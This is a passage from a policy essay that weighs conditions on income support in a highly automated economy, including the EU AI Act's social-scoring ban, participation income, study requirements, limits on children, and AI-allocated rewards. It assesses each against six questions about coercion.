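Both decisions are stricter than the main philosophical accounts of coercion, under which a $50 gift for a scan is not coercive because the offer leaves nobody worse off. They also stopped some poor people from earning money they wanted. But they were fairly easy to enforce, because the payer was a company and the regulator belonged to a government that gained nothing from the scans. When a government pays for consent, as India does for sterilization, the regulator has to oppose its own employer. A ban on paying for scans also would not prevent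 a state from requiring a scan before it paid someone a basic income.

### Social scores and automated decisions

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring, in which an AI system rates people over time by their behavior or personal traits. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A city could not, for example, refuse someone housing aid because an AI system scored them low for their social media posts.

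The Act does not ban behavioral conditions. A legislature could require recipients to study and could use attendance records to decide who is paid, because the records and the payments would belong to the same scheme.

Other duties apply to AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Developers must test and document these systems. Agencies must assign people to oversee them, assess their effect on fundamental rights and tell recipients that AI is involved. A recipient can then demand an explanation of the decision. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

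A company that breaks the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine public bodies at all, so the threat is weakest against the main providers of income support. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and would probably not cover much of Australia's flawed compliance system.

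### Five criteria for choosing a condition

All of these rules apply after a payer has decided what to ask for. Krubiner's dissertation, *Which Strings Attached?*, proposes criteria for that decision. She designed them for health programs that pay poor families and drew them from public health ethics, theories of social justice and the record of existing programs.

| Criterion | What the designer should ask | Example of a problem |
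|---|---|---|
| Likely benefit | Will the act bring the intended gain, how large is it, and will it last? | Nepal paid women to give birth in clinics. More had skilled help, but newborn deaths did not fall. |
| Risks and burdens | What harm or effort does the act involve? | In El Salvador some husbands became violent because male doctors had examined their wives. |
| Receptivity | Would people welcome the act without the money? | Some mothers whom India pays to use clinics may value giving birth at home. |
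| Attainability | Can people reasonably do it? | Few Huichol families in Mexico joined a program that required a long trek to health talks they could not follow. |
| Indirect effects | Who else gains or loses? | Extra patients can overwhelm a clinic, and food for a small child can mean less for an older one. |

Krubiner puts the burden of proof for the first criterion on the government, much as the German court did. The size of the gain also depends on what else is available. Paying patients to take an HIV test can be worthwhile where they can then get treatment, but without treatment the test may bring them stigma and distress with no medical benefit.

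Receptivity is the criterion most closely related to coercion. Krubiner separates welcome offers, which help people do what they already want, from neutral and unwelcome ones. When people resist, designers should find out why. The program can pay a bus fare if that is the obstacle, or correct mistaken ideas about the risks. Resistance that comes from deeply held values is much more serious, and Krubiner thinks overriding it needs a strong reason, such as protecting a child.

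When people cannot meet a condition, there is often a practical remedy. In Turkey some parents would not let their daughters travel to school with boys, so the program arranged separate transport. Conditions on outcomes are harder to fix, because effort may not be enough to meet them. In the Tanzanian trial that paid participants who tested negative for infections, women's results depended on their partners' conduct, and women were biologically more likely than men to catch an infection from the same exposure.

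Krubiner's later version adds a sixth consideration, how gains and burdens are distributed among recipients. Those with the most to gain may also find the condition hardest to meet. This pattern appeared in most of the trials that Anagol and colleagues reanalyzed.

Designers are supposed to weigh the criteria against one another, and failing one does not rule a condition out. This flexibility suits school attendance or vaccination, where the details matter, but it is less safe for sterilization. An official in 1976 who believed that population growth threatened the whole country could have concluded that the benefit to others outweighed people's resistance. A flat ban like the Tiahrt amendment does not allow that judgment. Nobody enforces the criteria either, so a government can ignore them without penalty.

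### Owning capital instead of receiving a payment

People who owned enough capital would not need to rely on rules limiting what a payer can do. Trammell and Ho set out an argument that owning capital is more secure than receiving a basic income. After the Industrial Revolution, employers needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities. Those workers could organize and strike until they won political rights. If robots did the work, strikes would lose their force, and a state might stop supporting people it no longer needed.

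Shareholders would keep some power. They can vote on how a company is run, and wherever it moves, they receive dividends directly from it rather than through a government. Trammell and Ho also describe an extreme version, in which each citizen owns particular machines and can switch them off, as workers once withdrew their labor. They acknowledge that such switches could be immensely dangerous if badly designed.

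Trammell and Ho counter that rich countries already support the elderly and others who do not work. They argue that taxpayers sustain this support by funding a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats, so no single rich person gains by refusing to pay. They conclude that fears of a collapse may be too fatalistic. But they see why people want a stronger guarantee, since the same reasoning could justify relying on the generosity of robot owners, which nobody proposes.

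One weakness of the counterargument is that workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old, whereas people who own a lot of capital would not expect to need a basic income.

The case for ownership is stronger when the danger is a new condition on payments rather than an end to them. A legislature can require benefit recipients to volunteer by amending a benefit law. To impose this duty on shareholders, it would have to seize their dividends or order banks to withhold them, and courts usually protect property more firmly than benefits. Someone who owns shares in many companies is also paid by each of them, so no single company can cut off the whole income. A public fund offers less protection because the state still decides who receives the dividend, as it does under Alaska's felony rule.

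The main obstacle is the amount of capital required. At a 4% annual return, paying one person $1,000 a month takes $300,000 of capital. Doing so for all of the roughly 260 million American adults would take $78 trillion, about eleven times the fund that Senator Sanders has proposed.

People could also sell their shares and become dependent again. Trammell and Ho note that governments could pay cash and let citizens buy capital themselves, but many might save too little or invest badly. Wide ownership might also benefit everyone by preventing a few people from gaining too much political power. Both are reasons to give people shares and restrict their sale. Whoever enforced the restriction would have some power over the owners, particularly if owners could sell only for purposes an official approved.

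A smaller holding would still help. If a person with $100 a month of other income also owned $90,000 in shares, a 4% annual return would pay them $300 a month. On the logarithmic model, the largest burden they would accept for a conditional payment of $1,000 would then fall from 2.40 to 1.25.

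## Conditions proposed for an automated economy, tested against the record

Few people have worked out what conditions might apply to income in an economy where machines do most of the work. The ideas published so far concern four things: contributing to society, studying, having fewer children, and behaving in ways that somebody approves of. The first has become a detailed academic scheme, while the last comes from one sentence of an essay. Six questions, which come from the evidence on earlier programs, apply to all of them:

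1. Does the payer already owe the person the money? If so, withholding it is a threat.
2. How much does someone who refuses have left to live on?
3. Can the person undo the act later?
4. Who checks, and does the checker gain from a particular answer?
5. Do rich people face the same rule?
6. Can people appeal before they lose money?

### Contributing to society

In 1996 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a participation income for people who take part in society through a job, unpaid care or volunteering. Earthbound Report's *What is a participation income* (2016) presents it as an answer to two common objections to basic income: that a payment limited to citizens leaves out immigrants who work and pay taxes, and that nobody should get money for nothing.

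Atkinson included the condition because he thought an unconditional income would struggle to win political support, and that a conditional one might prepare the way for it. McGann and Murphy (2021), in *Income Support in an Eco-Social State*, defend the condition on its merits. They would count care, ecological work, volunteering and political activity, and would pay individuals rather than households. The payment would shrink once a person's own income passed a fairly high threshold, and universal basic services would accompany it. They doubt that an unconditional income would lead men to do more of the care, and they worry that people would spend it on extra consumption instead of working less. In Social Europe's *Reconfiguring welfare in an eco-social state*, they object that present benefits treat only market work as a contribution, not that they have conditions.

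*New models for participation income* (2022) finds only a few scholars who base their plans on the idea, and they disagree about what should count. Cristian Pérez-Muñoz wants civic service, such as neighborhood clean-ups or volunteering in homeless shelters. Sophie Swaton prefers community projects, such as restoring heritage sites and setting up walking trails.

Checking these activities is the main practical problem. Laruffa, McGann and Murphy (2021), in *Enabling Participation Income for an Eco-Social State*, respond to an objection from Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton that officials cannot monitor compliance with vague rules, so the payment becomes a basic income by default, while strict enforcement of narrow rules turns it into workfare.

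Combining a broad list with strict enforcement also fails, because most of the people who lose money will have met the condition. Suppose that 99% of 1,000 recipients do something on the list, and that officials wrongly reject 2% of the valid claims. They will penalize about 20 people who contributed and at most 10 who did not. With a narrower list that only 90% satisfy, the same error rate leads to 18 wrongful penalties and up to 100 correct ones. Arkansas's work requirement was close to the broad-list case.

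Laruffa and colleagues answer that officials should rely on trust instead of sanctions and design the activities with recipients. They point to Dutch municipalities that let people on social assistance volunteer or study as well as look for work, without close monitoring. An evaluation found that participants gained more in confidence, wellbeing, perceived health and employment than a reference group. In a similar Scottish program for lone parents, 30% entered paid work, though that figure alone doesn't show how many would have done so anyway. All these schemes depended on strong local partnerships, which many places lack.

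Many other Dutch municipalities used the same 2015 law to impose strict monitoring and sanctions. A participation income that began with trust could therefore turn into workfare without any change in the legislation.

A related American idea is national service. The investor Esther Dyson, in *The case for Universal Basic…Service!*, suggests two years of full-time paid service between the ages of 18 and 23, voluntary at first but "as soon as possible required". The rich would have to take part too, and everyone would serve away from home. She assumes about 8 million participants at $100,000 each, or $800 billion a year. She calls her essay a prompt rather than an answer and does not say what would happen to someone who refused.

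A voluntary version already has funding. Former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched the organization RAISE US in June 2026, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2026). Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reports that its programs may include paid service years for high school graduates. Graduates could decline the offer without penalty.

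### Studying or training

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, advocated a conditional basic income several years ago in *AI Guru Andrew Ng on the Job Market of Tomorrow*. People without work would get support in return for studying.

More recent proposals mostly pair income with training without making one depend on the other. Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, has suggested some sort of basic income together with a lifelong mechanism for retraining (Rogelberg, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, 2026). In an interview with Axios, Raimondo rejects basic income as a "cop out" and says she wants policies that encourage companies to retrain and redeploy workers (*Raimondo charts moderate AI lane, leaves door open to 2028 run*, 2026). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* lists six American bills that would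 mainly fund training and better data, and questions whether such programs could expand fast enough.

In 2026 two nonprofits began paying an "AI Dividend" of $1,000 a month for a year to workers who had lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. They planned to support 25 to 50 people, and their initial $300,000 would cover 25. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN, 2026) quoted an article that described the payment as having no strings attached, but objected that it did not meet BIEN's definition of a basic income. newscontroller's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026) describes a program that comes with training, mentoring and project work. The training is a condition only if recipients must attend it to be paid.

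Training has a mixed record even when people want it. In Forward Future's *Gina Raimondo Says Basic Income Would End America*, Scott Santens, a basic income advocate, cites an evaluation of retraining that found a net loss to society of about $54,000 per participant. He makes an exception for programs that prepare people for particular jobs that employers are waiting to fill. Randomized trials of several such programs found large gains in earnings, some lasting more than a decade. Anthropic reads the evidence similarly, but also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by entrenching the link between income and employment.

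The successful programs depend on vacancies, which would be scarce if machines did most paid work. A study condition would then have to be justified by the value of learning itself. Schools could easily check enrollment and attendance, but in the trials, school conditions raised attendance much more than learning. A grant for anyone who wanted to study would avoid forcing a 58-year-old who had lost a career to take a course in order to pay the rent.

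### Having fewer children

In *Universal Income and Population Control Are Inexorably Tied*, Daniel Miessler supports basic income, which he calls a great idea with "a blade on the handle", but predicts that it will lead to calls for population control. He expects proposals to limit how many children people can have if they live only on basic income, to set an income requirement for larger families, and to rate parents' value to society before they have more children. He does not recommend these measures.

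His argument depends on four quantities: how many people create value, how much they create, how many only consume, and how fast each group has children. This suits an economy in which workers support everyone else, but it fits poorly where machines produce nearly everything, because the ratio of productive to unproductive people would hardly affect what a fund could pay. Output per head would still matter, as in Mill's and Hardin's arguments, but fertility is falling almost everywhere, so there is little reason to expect population to grow faster than output.

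Miessler's prediction is more plausible as a political forecast. American family caps and Britain's two-child limit already withheld money for additional children. Limits on children could be popular if most voters still had wages. They could also survive in a country where most people lived on public payments, if they affected only a minority with large families.

A second proposal would attach the condition to medical treatment instead of income. In *The Life-Legacy Tradeoff*, Md. Ar Rafi suggests that people who take drugs or other treatments to extend their lives should give up having biological children during treatment. Anyone could stop treatment and become eligible to have children again, nobody would have to choose either path, and the rule would apply regardless of wealth. Rafi, a chemical engineer in Bangladesh, offers the plan as a starting point that needs criticism. It has little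 visible support; on the Effective Altruism Forum, it received a score of −3 and no comments.

### Behaving in ways that AI systems approve

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei considered what might replace the present economy if human labor lost its value. He thought a large basic income might be only a small part of the answer. Another possibility he raised was an economy of AI systems that would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, a judgment "ultimately derived from human values". He said that this and the several alternatives he mentioned all had "tons of possible problems", and he warned of possible exploitative or dystopian outcomes. He has not adopted the AI-run economy idea since. His 2026 proposals set no behavioral conditions, and Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers* quotes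 him as calling basic income "better than nothing" while preferring a society where "everyone can contribute".

If income support depended on an AI system's judgment, nearly any conduct could become a condition. A legislature that requires school attendance has to write the rule down, but recipients would have to guess what the system rewarded, as mothers in Peru's Juntos program had to guess at its rules.

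Liberal governments also face the problem of neutrality, which *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) discusses. Under this principle, a state should not favor one view of a good life over another. A government that paid people more for gardening than for prayer or video games would be favoring one view, even if most people shared it.

Defenders of conditions could also cite the passage on AI in legal decisions in Amodei's essay. Researchers could study how such a system was trained and look inside it for hidden biases, which they cannot do with a human judge. That would help people challenge a decision, but an unbiased system could still put heavy pressure on them.

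A better safeguard would be a choice of payers. If many independent AI systems gave out resources, a person refused by one could turn to another, as a worker with two job offers can. This protection would disappear if all the systems learned similar values from similar data, because they would tend to refuse the same people.

### Would required activity replace what jobs provided?

Supporters of a contribution or study condition can argue that people need more than money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, partly supports this view. It compares research on people who lack ordinary jobs or do not need them, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and spouses who depend on a partner's income.

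After plant closures in Denmark, which has a strong welfare system, workers who lost their jobs had a 79% higher death rate that year and an 11% higher one twenty years later. Some of the harm from unemployment comes from losing things other than pay. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing, but status, a structured day and a shared purpose also mattered.

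Other activities can supply some of this. Volunteering measurably benefits older adults from about one hour a week, and more than two hours adds little. The American Medicaid rule requires 80 hours a month, about nine times as much as two hours a week. Useful activities also do not always help the person doing them. Occasional babysitting is generally associated with better mental health in grandparents, while caring for grandchildren full time can increase stress.

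Choice seems to matter as much as activity. People who retire voluntarily report better physical and mental health than those who feel forced out, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. Mothers who stay at home but want a job fare worse than mothers who work mainly for the money and would rather be at home. The volunteers studied had chosen to do it, and may have been healthier to begin with. The review cites no study of people who had to volunteer to keep their income.

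In Germany, unemployed people's life satisfaction rose when they became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. This was probably because nobody expected them to work any longer. A universal duty to contribute would keep that expectation in place by requiring everyone on public payments to be active. A participation income might reduce the stigma for carers, because their work would count as a contribution, but it would do so by singling out people who did none of the approved activities.

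Chan and colleagues conclude that money alone would fall well short. They recommend a range of options, including volunteering, civic roles and state jobs, that people could choose from without a condition on their income. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) similarly contrasts both basic income and a job guarantee, which offers work to everyone, with benefits that involve surveillance and work requirements.

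The review also describes dependence on the state in the Gulf, where citizens have long relied on well-paid public jobs and subsidies and have reported high wellbeing. When oil prices fell in the 2010s and governments cut subsidies, people protested, and the authorities often responded by restricting civic life. Those governments were not democracies, so the example shows what a payer can do when its citizens have little power. Other payers may not act the same way.

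### The verdicts

The table applies the six questions to each proposal. Where an author leaves a point open, the answer follows the most natural reading of the scheme.

| Question | Participation income | Income for study | Child limit on basic income | No children during life extension | Rewards chosen by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supports it? | A few scholars, firmly | Ng; others pair income with optional training | Miessler predicts it but does not recommend it | Rafi, as a starting point | Amodei, as one possibility in 2024 |
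| Does the payer owe the benefit already? | Partly, if machines are common wealth | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, once a basic income exists | Not while treatment is a luxury | Depends on who owns the AI |
| What is left after refusal? | Public services, but perhaps no cash | Possibly nothing | Possibly nothing | A normal lifespan | Possibly nothing |
| Can the person undo the act? | Yes | Yes | Not if the fertile years have passed | In principle | Usually |
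| Who checks? | Local officials, or nobody | Schools | The state, from birth records | Clinics | The AI systems |
| Do the rich face it? | No | No | No | Yes | Only if they need the resources |
| Is there an appeal? | Not worked out | Not worked out | Not worked out | A panel for unplanned pregnancies | Not worked out |
| Verdict | Acceptable without sanctions, or as a bonus | Acceptable as a bonus | Reject | Not justified at present birth rates | Reject as a main source of income |

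The child limit fails almost every test. It would threaten people's livelihoods over a decision they may be unable to change later, while leaving owners of capital free to have as many children as they liked. A study condition is easier to accept, because people can stop studying and would lose little by refusing a bonus. Participation income and the life-extension rule are harder to judge.

### The hard case for participation income

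McGann and Murphy's best reply to critics is that reciprocity is not only a conservative idea. The egalitarian philosophers John Rawls and Elizabeth Anderson both see society as a joint undertaking to which members should contribute. On this view, a person who takes the benefits and gives nothing back treats other citizens as mere instruments. Anderson counts raising children, volunteering and political work as contributions. Even if machines did the paid work, a democracy would still need citizens to take part.

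However, the duty in their scheme falls only on people who need the payment, so rich shareholders would owe nothing. Laruffa and colleagues accept that getting richer people to do such work might take significant tax changes. This also makes it less likely that a participation income would get well-paid men to share care work. Dyson's plan is more consistent because the rich would serve too.

A condition without sanctions avoids most of the coercion, but it is unclear what the condition adds. A government could use a label instead of a condition, as in Morocco's labelled cash transfer. It could describe the money as support for people who contribute and use the savings on monitoring to fund good places to volunteer. Supporters can reply that the condition wins votes, but the gain in popularity seems small, and politicians who promised a condition would come under pressure to enforce it.

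Whether a condition is coercive depends on how much a person keeps after refusing it. McGann and Murphy want universal services for housing, health care, food and other needs. If those services were good enough to live on, the cash would be like a bonus, and officials could attach a modest condition to it without much risk. But they also say that people need some cash even where services are generous. A safer design would pay that part unconditionally and make only the rest depend on participation.

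### The hard case for giving up children to live longer

Rafi's rule avoids several faults of the sterilization programs. It applies to rich and poor and requires no operation. Someone who refuses keeps the lifespan they would have had anyway, so the proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens today. Rafi's best reply to critics is that the burden falls on those who gain most and who cause the imbalance, whereas earlier policies often targeted the poor.

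Life extension given on condition of not having children would remain an offer only while the treatment was unusual. If it became ordinary medicine, public health services would probably provide it as they provide insulin. Withdrawing it from someone who had a child would then threaten that person's life.

The population argument is also weaker than Rafi thinks. He expects geometric growth if people live much longer and keep having children, but that would require more than two births per woman. At the present American rate of 1.6, each generation is about four-fifths the size of the one before. If nobody ever died, a generation of 100 million would have 80 million children and 64 million grandchildren, and the total would approach 500 million without passing it. At two births per woman, the population would grow by the same number each generation. The rate could rise above two if treatment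 prolonged fertility and people raised a second family at 90, but nobody knows whether they would want to.

The rule would also prevent more births the more pressure it put on people. It would prevent few births if treatment worked well from the age of 50, because most women would already have had their children, or if people could pause treatment for a year or two to have a child. It would prevent many only if treatment had to begin early and continue without a break, and a young adult would then have to choose between having children and living perhaps a century longer.

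Unplanned pregnancies would be the hardest to deal with. Rafi wants a grace period or a panel that would judge each case without punishing parent or child. But the rule's only penalty is to stop a parent's treatment, which would also hurt the child.
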